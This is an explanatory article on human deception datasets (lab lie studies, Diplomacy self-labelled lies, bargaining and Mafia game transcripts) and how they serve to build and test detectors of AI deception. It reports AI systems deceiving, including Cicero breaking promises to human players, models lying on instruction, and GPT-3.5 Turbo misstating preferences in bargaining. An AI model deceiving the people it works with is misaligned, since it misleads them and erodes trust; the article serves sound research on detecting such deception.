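# Human deception datasets as training and test data for AI deception detectors

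## What a deception detector learns from examples of lying

A human deception dataset is a collection of statements that people made, each labelled as honest or meant to mislead. Psychologists assemble them to find out whether liars use language differently from honest speakers, and computer scientists use them to build programs that sort lies from truths. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can also mislead their users, and Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, count more than a dozen AI systems that have learned to deceive. Human deception datasets now interest people who want to detect such cases. They are an obvious starting point for building a detector, but their usefulness depends on what a program learns from them.

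### Lies, and true statements that deceive

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying has two main parts: the speaker makes a statement that he believes to be false, and he intends the person he addresses to believe it. A true statement can therefore be a lie if the speaker believes it is false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner lies to his interrogators by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade happens to be in the cemetery.

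Deception is broader than lying because it doesn't require a false statement. In the encyclopedia's example, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, and Mary knows it, but she also went on a date with Valentino the night before. A fact-checker would find nothing false in her answer, which she chose so that John would wrongly conclude she hadn't seen him.

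*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition of deception that requires only a deliberate attempt. Deception in this sense is an attempt to make someone believe what the deceiver thinks is false, with or without a false statement. Many philosophers use the word "deceive" only for attempts that succeed, but that usage is hard to apply to a dataset because the people who compile it seldom know what the listener ended up believing.

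Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, which is a problem when the speaker is an AI system that may not have beliefs. Park and colleagues avoid this problem by defining AI deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, which a system can do whether or not it has beliefs itself. Their practical test is whether the same behaviour would count as deceptive in a human, so human deception is already the standard before anyone trains a detector.

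### Building a classifier

Most detectors are supervised classifiers, which learn from labeled examples. A researcher collects statements, labels each one as truthful or deceptive, turns each into a row of numbers, fits a formula that separates the two groups, and tests the formula on statements that were not used to fit it. *Lying Words* (Newman, Pennebaker and colleagues, 2003) is a good example because every step is easy to see.

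"Lying Words: Predicting Deception from Linguistic Styles" uses 568 samples of speech and writing from 287 students in five studies. In three of the studies, students argued both for their real view on abortion and for the opposite view, speaking on video, typing or writing by hand. In the fourth, students described people they liked and disliked, sometimes honestly and sometimes pretending to feel the opposite. The fifth was a mock crime in which half the students took a dollar from a book and all the students denied taking it when interrogated. The labels in these studies came from the experimental set-up, but other datasets get theirs in different ways, and labels can't always be checked. Of the 289 research reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed, 36 used data whose ground truth (the evidence behind the label) anyone could verify.

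To get numbers, Newman and colleagues used a program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, or LIWC, which reports what share of a text's words falls into each of its categories. They discarded categories that reflected the topic, along with very rare ones and those a transcriber could influence, and kept 29. They then expressed each share as a distance from the average of its own study, in standard deviations. The fitting method was logistic regression, which gives each category a weight and adds up the results. Their final formula, apart from a constant, was:

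score = 0.260 × (I, me, my) + 0.250 × (he, she, they) − 0.217 × (negative emotion words) + 0.419 × (exclusive words) − 0.259 × (motion verbs)

A higher score means a text is more likely to be truthful. Exclusive words are words such as "but", "except" and "without". A text whose use of them is one standard deviation above average has about 1.5 times the odds of being truthful, other things equal.

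To test on unseen cases, Newman and colleagues fitted a formula to four studies and applied it to the fifth, holding out each study in turn. It classified 59%, 59% and 67% of samples correctly in the three abortion studies, 53% in the study about friends and 48% in the mock crime. Guessing would score 50%. The paper's better-known figures, 61% overall and 67% on abortion, come from a final formula fitted to all five studies and scored on the same texts. The held-out results are more trustworthy and lower, averaging about 61% across the three abortion studies when weighted by size.

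Like every method of this kind, logistic regression puts weight on whatever separates the two groups of examples. It cannot distinguish signs of lying in general from signs of a student arguing insincerely about abortion, and Newman and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the two. The same problem would arise in a dataset where the liars wrote at greater length than the honest speakers or were a different group of people.

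### Why a lie might read differently

The word categories in that formula have a basis in psychological theory. Psychologists have several theories about why lying should affect language, and each predicts its own cues, which are measurable features that occur at different rates in lies and truths.

One theory is that liars distance themselves from their statements, so they may avoid "I", which signals ownership. Newman and colleagues added that liars may feel guilty, which would raise the rate of words like "hate" and "worthless". According to cognitive load theory, inventing a story and keeping it consistent leaves a liar less capacity for drawing distinctions. Exclusive words should therefore become rarer, and simple verbs of movement more common, because "I walked home" is easy to add to an invented story.

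Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, describe two further theories about how true and false accounts differ in detail. According to reality monitoring, memories of real events contain more sights, sounds, places and times than imagined events do, so true accounts should include more of them. According to the verifiability approach, liars know that someone might check a name or a location, so they keep to claims that nobody can check.

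These ideas are sensible, but the evidence for them is thin. *Cues to deception* (DePaulo and colleagues, 2003), a meta-analysis, combined 1,338 estimates of 158 verbal and nonverbal cues. Liars were somewhat less forthcoming and more tense, and their stories were less compelling, but many behaviours had little or no link to deceit. Newman and colleagues report that for self-reference, the pronoun cue, the meta-analysis found an average difference of 0.01 standard deviations over 12 estimates, which ranged from −0.91 to +0.86. They object, fairly, that the underlying studies counted different things under one name. But the results of their own five studies also disagree, even though all five used the same counting method. Liars said "I" much less often when typing about abortion (a difference of 0.85) and slightly more often in the mock crime (a difference of 0.24).

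Other cues also change direction between settings. *On lying and being lied to* (Hancock and colleagues, 2008) found that liars in 242 transcripts of text chat did use fewer self-oriented pronouns. But they also used more words overall and more sense words such as "seeing" and "touching", the opposite of what cognitive load and reality monitoring would suggest. Cues also vary with culture, and Velutharambath and colleagues cite research in which people from collectivistic cultures used the first person more when lying.

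People mostly cannot hear what the word counts miss. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of deception judgments*, pooled results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who had no special aids or training. The judges were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of truths and only 47% of lies, partly because people tend to assume that others are honest. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, set out two possible explanations. One is that people rely on the wrong signs, such as avoiding eye contact, which Levine (2018) notes people all over the world associate with lying. The other is that there are few valid signs to find. The difference matters a good deal for software, because a program can correct a bad choice of cues only if valid ones exist.

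### Measuring a detector when lies are rare

Newman and colleagues tested on sets that were about half lies. Lies are rarer in most real conversation, and a detector's accuracy can then be very misleading. If 50 of 1,000 messages are lies (a base rate of 5%), a program that labels every message true is 95% accurate but detects none of the lies.

Two other measures expose this. Recall is the share of lies that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged messages that really are lies. On the 400 abortion samples, Newman's final formula flagged 135 of the 200 lies and 69 of the 200 truths, a recall of 68% and a precision of 66%. Here is what the same rates would produce on the 1,000 messages:

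| Detector | Lies flagged (of 50) | Truths flagged (of 950) | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "true" | 0 | 0 | 95% | 0% | undefined |
| Newman's formula, same error rates | 34 | 328 | 66% | 68% | 9% |

The formula still distinguishes lies from truths as well as before, but there are now so many more truths that about ten of every eleven flags are false alarms. An average human judge, at the rates reported in Bond and DePaulo, would have a precision of roughly 6%, hardly better than flagging messages at random.

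Most classifiers give each message a score, and the user sets the threshold above which a message counts as a suspected lie. A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. It measures how often a random lie scores as more suspicious than a random truth. The 1,000 messages contain 47,500 pairs of a lie and a truth (50 × 950), and an AUROC of 0.8 means that the lie scores higher in 38,000 of them. The program that always answers "true" gives every message the same score, and since ties count as half, its AUROC is 0.5.

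AUROC compares lies with truths in pairs, so it stays the same whether lies make up half the messages or a twentieth. This helps when comparing detectors across datasets, but a detector with a respectable AUROC can still have the 9% precision shown in the table. Accuracy can also mislead, even in published work. Loconte and colleagues put the pooled accuracy of automated detectors at 74.4% on balanced data. Where one class made up 90% of the examples, they estimated an average of 83.6%, but a program that always named the larger class would get 90%.

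### From human liars to machines

Given cues this weak, why would anyone expect human lies to help with AI? Part of the attraction is practical. In a well-made human dataset the deceiver is known. A false answer from a chatbot may be a plain error, and Park and colleagues are careful to separate such confabulation from deception. Some human records also come with real incentives, as when people lie to win a game or to escape a conviction, and DePaulo and colleagues found that cues were more pronounced in people who were motivated to succeed. (Laboratory data often lack this advantage. The most that anyone in Newman's studies stood to gain was a dollar.)

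Language models learned to write by imitating human text, so if human lies have a characteristic style, models may have absorbed it. This is a conjecture. Park and colleagues point out that models repeat falsehoods from human text, such as the belief that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, but this is evidence that models pick up false content and doesn't show that they pick up the style of human lies.

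However, the cue theories explain the cues by human feelings and mental effort. They hold that people who lie avoid "I" to distance themselves, use bitter words out of guilt, and simplify because invention is tiring. There is no strong reason to think that a language model feels discomfort, or that describing an invented hotel room takes it more effort than describing a real one. A model could still show the cues by imitating people, but it could just as well lack them, and only a test on machine lies can settle which is true.

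People tend to take longer to answer when they lie. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (Morales, Dominik and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar sign of effort in language models by counting reasoning tokens, the small chunks of text a model generates as it reasons before answering. The researchers gave three models 210 multiple-choice questions and told each to play a truth-teller, a liar or a "bullshitter" who speaks without regard for the truth. Truthful answers took fewer reasoning tokens than lies in all three models, by 10% in Gemma, 51% in GPT-OSS and 68% in Qwen.

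That result resembles the human pattern, but the result for the third role, the bullshitter, does not. A bullshitter does not need to keep track of the truth, so Morales and colleagues expected this role to use the fewest tokens. Instead, all three models used more tokens for it than for telling the truth. The models may have used the extra tokens to work out an odd instruction or to reconcile it with training that favours honesty, and some of their reasoning does focus on what the role requires. The models also lied on request, so the experiment does not test spontaneous deception. Each reply was a single letter, so it showed little trace of any extra effort.

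That study compares a machine measurement with a known human one, which is a different use of human data from training a detector. In training, researchers fit a classifier to examples of human lies, and the classifier then has to work on a model's statements. In a comparison, the human data show how people behave in a task, so that researchers can give a model the same task and see whether it deceives as often or in the same way. A dataset may serve one purpose well and the other badly. For example, if models lie in a style of their own, a detector trained on human lies will fail on them, but a comparison can report the difference as a finding.

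Detectors also differ in what they take as input. A text detector needs only words, so researchers can fit it to human statements and run it unchanged on a model's output. An activation probe is a simple classifier that uses measurements of a model's internal activity while the model processes or writes text. It requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders often lack. Researchers can build a probe by the same steps as Newman's formula, with these measurements in place of word counts. But human liars produce no model activations, so their lies can enter a probe's training only as text for the model to read, and the model's activity while reading someone else's lie may not resemble its activity when it produces one.

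## Diplomacy and bargaining records, where players label their own lies

Only the speaker knows for certain whether a message was meant to deceive, and most liars have good reason not to say. Players of the board game Diplomacy have less reason to keep quiet, because everyone expects lies and many players are proud of theirs. In *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), Peskov, Cheng and colleagues took advantage of this to collect 17,289 private messages from 12 games in which players marked their own lies as they sent them. These labels suit a definition of deception that depends on what the deceiver thinks.

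### How the game produces lies

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, which allow a power to build armies and fleets, and a player who captures more than half of them wins. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, then reveal their orders simultaneously. The game involves no chance. If two powers contest a territory, the side with more units takes it. Instead of moving, a unit can "support" another player's move by adding its strength to it.

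The powers start out roughly equal, so players need each other's help to advance. A typical deal trades support this turn for support the next, but the rules do not enforce it. A player who intends to break a deal wants the partner to trust it until the orders are revealed, when it is too late to defend.

Peskov and colleagues ran the negotiations through a bot on the chat service Discord. Before the bot delivered a message, its sender had to choose whether to label it truthful or intended to deceive. The researchers asked senders to label a message a lie if it mixed truth with lies. Recipients then marked whether most of the messages seemed truthful. Players earned at least $40 for finishing a game, which could take a month. The winner or winners shared a $24 bonus, and whoever told the most successful lies earned a $10 bonus. The $10 bonus might have tempted someone to mark everything as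 a lie, so the researchers kept it small and watched for abuse. No player marked more than about 20% of messages as lies.

The instructions used the usual narrow definition of lying, but players seem to have applied the label more widely. In one exchange Italy, whose alliance with Germany was collapsing, wrote "I have a reputation in this hobby for being sincere" and marked the message as a lie, though the statement may have been true.

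Other lies contain no factual claim. In a sample conversation on *Diplomacy*, the dataset's University of Maryland web page, Russia opens the game by greeting Turkey and proposing an alliance, and labels the greeting a lie. Turkey believes it. Two messages later Russia lies again, agreeing to keep the Black Sea free of fleets, and by the end it is apologising for stabbing Turkey in the back. Honest players routinely open with similar greetings, so a detector that reads only the first message has very little evidence of the lie.

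Each message has two labels, and Peskov and colleagues named the four possible combinations. A "Cassandra" message, named after the prophet nobody believed, is a truth that the recipient took for a lie.

| Name | Sender's label | Receiver's label | From a real message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | Truth | Truth | "Just checking in, letting you know the embassy is open" |
| Cassandra | Truth | Lie | "I literally will not message anyone else until you and I have a plan." |
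| Deceived | Lie | Truth | "You, sir, are a terrific ally." |
| Caught | Lie | Lie | "I sincerely wanted to work something out with you last turn" |

Senders marked only 591 of the 13,132 messages in the nine training games as lies, a base rate of 4.5%. Recipients suspected almost as many, 566, but senders had not marked most of those as lies.

### How many lies people and programs caught

For the final test Peskov and colleagues set aside two whole games, so that a program could not do well by memorising the plots of the games it had trained on. Lies were more common there. Of 2,475 test messages on which the researchers compared players with their best model, 207 were lies, or 8.4%. The recipients caught 42 of those 207. (The paper also states that humans spot 93.9% of lies, but this cannot be right as worded, since its own table shows them catching about a fifth.)

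The paper scores detectors by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number that is high only when both are high. Lie F1 is the score for lies alone. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for lies and the F1 for truths, so a program that labels every message true still scores close to 50 out of 100.

| Detector | Macro F1 | Lie F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human recipients | 58.1 | 22.5 |
| Neural network with earlier messages and power difference | 58.0 | 26.1 |
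| Word lists for rhetoric | 49.4 | 21.9 |
| Always answers "true" | 47.8 | 0 |
| Random guessing | 39.6 | 14.2 |

The human lie F1 of 22.5, with a recall of about 20%, implies a precision of roughly 25%, so about three of every four suspicions were wrong. The recipients did only modestly better than chance, even though they were experienced players who had met their opponents many times in the same game, could compare stories with other players and stood to lose territory if they guessed wrong.

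The strongest model was a neural network that took as input the conversation up to the message in question and the difference in supply centres between the two players, on the theory that a stronger player may feel freer to lie. It caught 38 of the 207 lies, slightly fewer than the human recipients did, and its higher lie F1 came from raising fewer false alarms. The network and the recipients often caught different lies. They both caught only 10 of the same lies, and both missed 137. The network did better on vague excuses and grand promises about the future, while the recipients did better on claims they could check by asking a third player.

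A simpler model, logistic regression on individual words, shows which words helped distinguish lies from truth. Words that profess sincerity, such as "sincerely" and "frankly", predicted lies. Casual forms of address like "dude" strongly predicted truth, as did question words. "Berlin" also predicted truth, while "Budapest" and "Sevastopol" predicted lies, because players fight over those two places and mostly leave Berlin alone. These place-name patterns are real in Diplomacy but useless anywhere else. The sincerity words seem more likely to be useful in other settings, though even they may reflect how Diplomacy players talk.

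### Betrayals without labels, and lies without enough examples

The word lists in the table come from *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015), an earlier study of the game. The researchers had no access to what players were thinking, so they inferred betrayal from the moves. They defined a friendship as a run of mutual support lasting at least three seasons of game time, and a betrayal as a friendship followed by at least two attacks. They found 250 betrayals and paired each with a friendship of similar length, at a similar stage of the game, that was not followed by an attack. Without this pairing, a classifier could succeed just by detecting that a game was nearly over.

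Niculae and colleagues found that the language between two allies changes before one attacks the other. They used lists that group words by rhetorical function, such as making a claim, giving a premise, comparing, or talking about the future. When Peskov and colleagues applied the lists to single messages, lies contained more subjective language and more premises, while truthful messages contained more words that extend a point, such as "additionally". The earlier study is evidence about relationships that are going wrong, and only indirectly about lying, because a friendship that ends in an attack may have been sincere until the last season, and a player can lie to someone they never attack.

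A large model trained on only 591 lies can easily memorise them. In *PU-Lie*, Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues (2025) tried positive-unlabeled learning, which suits cases where someone has confirmed a few positive examples and nobody has checked the rest, such as a bank's list of proven frauds among millions of transactions. The *PU-Lie* program treats all messages other than the confirmed lies as a mixture of lies and truths, and assumes in advance that 5% of messages are lies. Its inputs are a fixed language model's representation of each message, counts of pronouns and hedges, a sentiment score and the state of the game. Because the language model stayed fixed, the program had only 1,345 adjustable numbers, compared with about 2.3 million in one of the networks it was tested against.

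PU-Lie reached a macro F1 of 0.60, which Kuwar and colleagues present as a new best. That is about 0.02 higher than the 0.58 that Peskov and colleagues reported. The gain looks larger in the paper because the comparison models there score lower, with a network of a similar type reaching only 0.49. Kuwar and colleagues give no separate score for lies, so there is no way to tell how many more lies PU-Lie caught.

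The method's premise also fits this dataset badly. According to the University of Maryland's description, every message has a sender label of true or false, and only receiver labels are sometimes missing. PU-Lie treats the truthful messages as unlabelled, although their senders had labelled them true. One could defend this choice by arguing that some players hide lies even from the researchers, and Peskov and colleagues acknowledge that people find it hard to call their own statements lies. But that differs from the PU-Lie paper's argument and would need evidence of how often players mislabel their messages.

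### Judging the offer as well as the words

A player who receives a suspicious offer asks what the other side would gain by breaking the deal. Earlier detectors could not estimate this, because the most they were given about the state of the game was which power was stronger. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang et al., 2025) introduced CTRL-D, which estimates that gain using part of Cicero, Meta's AI system that plays Diplomacy at a high level and negotiates in ordinary English.

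CTRL-D first extracts a proposal from the message. In one real example of a lie, Austria offers to support another player's army into Kiel in exchange for support into Bulgaria. A parser turns this offer into two sets of orders, those Austria requests and those it promises.

It then estimates what the proposal is worth. Cicero has a value function, a formula learned through play that takes the position on the board and everyone's orders and returns the future reward each player can expect. CTRL-D uses it to compare outcomes that might follow the message. Writing V for the expected reward of the player who receives the offer and D for that of the player who makes it, the three quantities are:

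bait = V(accept, promise kept) − V(own plan, promise kept)

switch = V(accept, promise kept) − V(accept, promise broken)

edge = D(accept, promise broken) − D(own plan, promise broken)

Bait measures how attractive the offer looks if it is honest, switch measures the damage to a player who accepts and is then betrayed, and edge measures what the betrayer gains from having been believed. In a hypothetical example, the receiver expects 0.20 by ignoring Austria, 0.30 if the deal goes through and 0.05 if Austria backs out. The bait is 0.10 and the switch is 0.25. If Austria would get 0.40 by betraying a player who accepted and 0.25 by betraying one who ignored the offer, the edge is 0.15. The "own plan" in these formulas is an order that Cicero's strategy would choose for the receiver, because the receiver's actual plan is unknown.

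Finally, a small neural network uses the three numbers and a representation of the message's text to predict whether the message is a lie. Wongkamjan and colleagues trained it on 344 messages from the Peskov dataset whose proposals experts had written out by hand, and 1,500 others that the parser handled. They tested it on 1,000 more, of which 80 were lies.

For comparison, *Should I Trust You?* (2025) reports results for two prompted versions of Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Both versions received the board, the message and the orders that Cicero would expect from the sender. In one, Llama judged directly whether the sender was being deceptive. In the other, it compared each expected order with the message, and the message counted as deceptive if at least half of the orders did not match. The paper's introduction mentions a fine-tuned Llama, meaning one given further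 training on the task, but the paper reports figures only for the two prompted versions. Its project page also describes the baselines as zero-shot prompting, that is, instructions without training examples.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, direct judgment | 0.095 | 0.551 |
| Llama, comparing orders | 0.147 | 0.065 |
| Network from Peskov and colleagues | 0.263 | 0.171 |
| CTRL-D | 0.950 | 0.238 |
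| CTRL-D with proposals corrected by hand | 0.960 | 0.300 |

Llama's direct judgments were nearly useless. It flagged 45.5% of all messages, but only 8% were lies, so flagging at random would have had a precision of 0.08. It tended to treat any difference between a message and Cicero's expected orders as a sign of deceit, although a player usually has several reasonable moves. A larger or newer model might well do better.

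CTRL-D's precision is remarkably high by comparison, but it rests on only 20 flagged messages, 19 of which were lies. With so small a sample, the true precision could plausibly be as low as 75%. The test messages were also simply those not used for training. The paper does not mention holding out whole games, which Peskov and colleagues did, so some test messages may come from conversations the network had partly seen.

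Of the 61 lies that CTRL-D missed, 41 contained no proposal for its parser to extract. The method cannot detect flattery, false excuses or feigned uncertainty, and a rough keyword count by Wongkamjan and colleagues suggests that only about a third of the lies in the dataset concern specific moves. The researchers aimed to maximise recall, so that a warning would make players stop and think, but their detector flags few messages and is usually right about the ones it flags.

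Even on the messages it can assess, CTRL-D measures a player's motive to lie rather than whether the player is lying. It gives the same bait, switch and edge scores to an honest player and a dishonest one who make the same offer from the same position. Its only false alarm was an honest message from Germany to Russia, sent when Germany could have gained in the short term from a betrayal but chose not to.

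This could be an advantage for detecting lies by AI systems, because the three numbers depend on the board and the orders and would be the same whether a person or a program wrote the message. They are therefore less exposed to the authorship confound than word counts are. But the neural network also takes the text as input, and the published comparison includes no version without the text, so it is unknown how much of the performance comes from the three numbers.

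Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran CTRL-D on Meta's archive of 40,000 online games, which contains messages from both people and Cicero. The archive lacks proper lie labels, so reviewers checked whether the sender's final orders matched the promise in each message CTRL-D flagged. It flagged 1.4% of messages, and 72.7% of those involved a broken promise, compared with 28.2% of those flagged by the order-comparing version of Llama. The paper does not separate the results by sender, so although some of Cicero's messages may have been among those tested, it gives no figure for how well the detector works on an AI player.

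### What players made of Cicero

Cicero's messages have been labelled, but by the people who received them. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, organised 24 games in which two to four humans played against several copies of Cicero. The humans knew that some opponents were machines and, as in the Peskov study, marked their own lies and the messages they suspected. Cicero won 20 of the games.

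The humans marked 14.4% of Cicero's 6,960 messages to them as lies, against 7.1% of the 2,276 messages they received from one another. These labels record receivers' suspicions, so they don't establish that Cicero lied twice as often as people did. Receivers in the same games were poor judges of messages between humans, where the sender's label allows a check. Only 5 of their 162 suspicions were correct, or about 3%, when roughly 2% of all messages between humans were lies.

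Players also became good at identifying the bots, and a person who has spotted a bot may distrust it for that reason alone. If so, the 14.4% partly reflects who wrote the messages, so the authorship confound affects human judges too. Cicero's honest mistakes could also cause distrust, since a message that contradicts the position on the board may look like a lie.

People also lied more to Cicero than to each other. They marked 273 lies to Cicero and 45 to other humans. The paper reports these as 3.7% and 0.6% of all the messages humans sent, which exaggerates the gap because they sent far more messages to Cicero. They marked about 5% of their messages to Cicero as lies, compared with about 2% of their messages to other humans. A dataset of messages from people to machines may therefore differ from one of messages between people, at least in how common lies are.

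Cicero did not label its own messages, so Wongkamjan and colleagues looked for something they could measure from outside. They counted a commitment as broken if a player promised an action and the final orders did not contain it. By this measure Cicero behaved better than the humans:

| Sender and recipient | Messages that broke a commitment |
|---|---|
| Human to human | 1.5% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% |
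| Cicero to human | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% |

The program that counted the broken commitments had a precision of 0.51, so about half of its detections were mistakes, mostly because it misread complicated English. If it misread humans more often than Cicero, some of the difference between them would disappear. It also missed deception that didn't involve a particular move, such as when one human player cheerfully agreed to an alliance with Cicero without intending to honour it.

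A broken promise may not be a lie, even when the program reads it correctly. Suppose Germany tells England that its fleet will move to Sweden, and means it. Before orders are due, Germany learns that France is about to attack and sends the fleet to Denmark instead, without telling England. Wongkamjan and colleagues still call this deception because it leaves England with a false belief. It would not count under a definition that requires an attempt to deceive, because Germany believed the message when sending it. The player may also have entered the wrong order by accident, or may falsely claim to have done so.

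This distinction is central to the dispute about Cicero's honesty. Meta tried to make Cicero honest, partly by training it on a "truthful" subset of human data. In an online question session, the developers, writing as MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero might change its mind about a move but "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". *we need to talk about cicero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that Cicero nevertheless used deception several times in its games, and that Park and colleagues documented these cases after Meta's original article had flagged none of them.

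Both accounts make sense given how Cicero writes. It first chooses a set of moves and then generates a message to fit them. A message can match the plan when it is written and become false minutes later, when the system recalculates and finds better moves. For a player who relied on the message, the result is the same as if it had been a lie. Training on truthful messages can teach a model to describe its current plan accurately, but it doesn't train it to stick to that plan.

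Cicero's internal plans could also have served as something like sender labels. Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded 2,632 plans, and comparing each message with the plan behind it would show whether Cicero was misdescribing its intentions when it wrote. They instead used the plans to measure persuasion, by checking whether players changed their moves after a suggestion.

### Bargaining over items with known values

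Claims about preferences in a bargaining experiment are easier to check than promises, because plans change but the researcher assigns each player's preferences and they stay fixed. In the Deal or No Deal dataset, two people divide a few books, hats and balls, and each is privately told how many points each kind of item is worth to them. If a player says hats matter most but gets one point per hat and three per ball, anyone with the data can see that the claim is false. The CaSiNo dataset has a similar structure, with campers negotiating over food, water and firewood according to private priorities.

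This is better evidence than a broken promise in one respect, because the player saw the values before speaking, so a later change of plan cannot explain the mismatch. The check also doesn't depend on players confessing, and a program can apply it to a language model playing the game. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) used Deal or No Deal this way to compare models instructed to deceive with the same models on default settings. Most were much less deceptive by default, particularly the Llama 3.1 models, but GPT-3.5 Turbo still scored high on the paper's measure of the mismatch.

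Neither bargaining dataset has sender or receiver labels. The check finds statements that conflict with the speaker's values for the items, but some of these will be mistakes or loose talk. "I'd love the hats" may be a lie about priorities or a true remark from someone who would also love the balls. The datasets also don't record whether the partner believed it. The check misses deception that uses only true statements, such as praising the hats at length and never mentioning the balls. A Diplomacy player could have marked such a message as a lie.

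## Mafia and Werewolf transcripts, where the label is the player's role

Mafia, also called Werewolf, is a social deduction game, a party game in which a secret minority must hide its role from the other players. Dmitry Davidoff invented it in the 1980s as a contest between an informed minority and an uninformed majority. Because the rules assign some players a deceptive role, Mafia players don't have to tell researchers when they are lying, unlike the Diplomacy players.

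Each player secretly receives a role at random. A few are mafia members (or werewolves) and know who their partners are. The others are bystanders (or villagers) and know only their own role. At night, the mafia secretly choose someone to kill. By day, all the survivors discuss who the killers might be and vote to execute one player. The bystanders win by executing every mafia member, and the mafia win once they equal the bystanders in number.

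*Finding deceivers in social context with large language models* (Yoo and Kim, 2024) gives an example with six players, of whom A and B are mafia. A and B kill C on the first night, and the next day the players vote to execute A. B kills D on the second night, leaving B, E and F. These three vote to execute E, which leaves one mafia member and one bystander, so the mafia win.

A mafia member who admitted the role would be executed at the next vote, so the mafia have a strong reason to mislead, while the bystanders have a strong reason to be honest. Researchers can then take the labels from the game's records. These role labels treat everything a player says as deceptive if that player had a deceiver's role. *Development of a Chinese werewolf deception database* makes this assumption explicit by calling werewolves "liars" and villagers "truth-tellers".

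Random role assignment also draws the deceivers and the honest players from the same group of people, since a player may be a deceiver in one game and innocent in the next.

### Forum posts, quick chats and videos

The largest of the three main collections comes from Mafiascum, a forum that has hosted games since 2002. *The Mafiascum Dataset* (De Ruiter and Kachergis, 2018) combines each player's posts from one game into a single document, for a total of 9,676 documents from 685 games. The documents average 3,940 words, and about 23% come from mafia members. A "day" on the forum usually lasts two weeks, so players can compose their posts carefully. The dataset leaves out each player's last 24 hours of posts because innocent players tend to keep talking after a vote has gone against them, while mafia members often go quiet to protect their partners. A classifier could have learned that difference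 instead of signs of deception.

For *Putting the Con in Context* (2022), Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero recruited 460 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 44 games with 421 players and 2,162 messages. The games had no special roles. Each day's discussion lasted two and a half minutes, and the messages are short and casual ("I bet it's Mandy. Mandy is an evil name"). These games have become a common test set, and *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) uses them as the human baseline for games played by language models.

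*Werewolf Among Us* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents a dataset of 199 games on video, almost all One Night Ultimate Werewolf, with 26,647 utterances. Annotators labelled each utterance's persuasion strategy, such as accusation, defence or a claim about one's own identity, but not whether it was a lie. They also recorded each player's vote, starting role and ending role. The two roles can differ because in this version some players swap cards during the night, usually without the affected players knowing. A villager who unknowingly ends up with a werewolf card may honestly claim to be a villager the next morning, but a label based on her ending role would mark her as a deceiver.

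### Which cues distinguished the mafia

De Ruiter and Kachergis tested cues that a meta-analysis of 44 studies had linked to deception, plus two specific to forums. The middle column below gives the AUROC for each cue. An AUROC above 0.5 means that mafia documents tend to score higher on the cue than innocent ones.

| Feature of the posts | AUROC | Deceivers in earlier studies |
|---|---|---|
| Message length | 0.552 | – |
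| The word "but" | 0.543 | Used fewer such words |
| Third-person pronouns | 0.533 | Used more |
| Quantifiers | 0.532 | Used fewer |
| Sensory words | 0.520 | Used fewer |
| Negative emotion words | 0.499 | Used more |
| First-person pronouns | 0.498 | Used fewer |
| Second-person pronouns | 0.476 | Used more |
| Sentence length | 0.453 | Wrote shorter sentences |
| Messages per day | 0.453 | – |

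(The caption of the paper's own table gives the opposite direction, but its text consistently treats values above 0.5 as more common among the mafia.)

All the differences are small. Even for message length, the strongest cue, the mafia document has the higher value in only 55 of 100 pairs. First-person pronouns, which had a large weight in Newman's formula, show no difference, and neither do negative emotion words. Of the 18 cues taken from earlier research, six differed reliably between the groups, but four of them differed in the opposite direction from the one that research predicted.

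Mafia members wrote longer messages but posted less often. De Ruiter and Kachergis suggest that innocent players post ideas as they occur to them, since their thoughts are genuine, while mafia members wait and then add detail to support their story. They also think mafia members may use "but" often and "you" rarely because they are trying to persuade people instead of conversing with them. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers thought of them after seeing the results.

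De Ruiter and Kachergis combined these weak cues in a logistic regression, along with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent how a word is typically used. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.593, compared with 0.566 for the cues alone. Each document contained a player's entire output. On documents of at least 5,000 words, the AUROC was 0.651, which means the classifier ranked a mafia member above an innocent player about two times in three. (The abstract gives 0.68 for these documents, which matches the paper's detailed figure for documents of 5,000 to 6,999 words.) The researchers also tried to classify single posts, but soon gave up because the results were unpromising.

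### How well programs found the mafia

Ibraheem and colleagues trained several models on 39 of their games and tested them on the other five. One of these models used GPT-2, an early text generator, which they trained to continue a game's conversation given the role of the next speaker. To judge a player, the program works out how probable that player's messages would be if a mafia member had written them, and how probable if a bystander had. It then applies Bayes' rule:

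P(mafia | messages) = P(mafia) × P(messages | mafia) ÷ P(messages)

In the five test games, 39 players spoke, 10 of them mafia. The researchers told each model how many mafia there were and had it name the ten most suspicious players. The two best models each found five of the ten mafia. Ten players picked at random would include 2.6 mafia on average, and five or more about one time in 18, so the evidence that the models beat chance is modest. Their accuracy was 74%, against 62% for random guessing, but calling everyone a bystander would also have scored 74%. Ibraheem and colleagues conclude that the text didn't contain enough information for their models to determine roles reliably.

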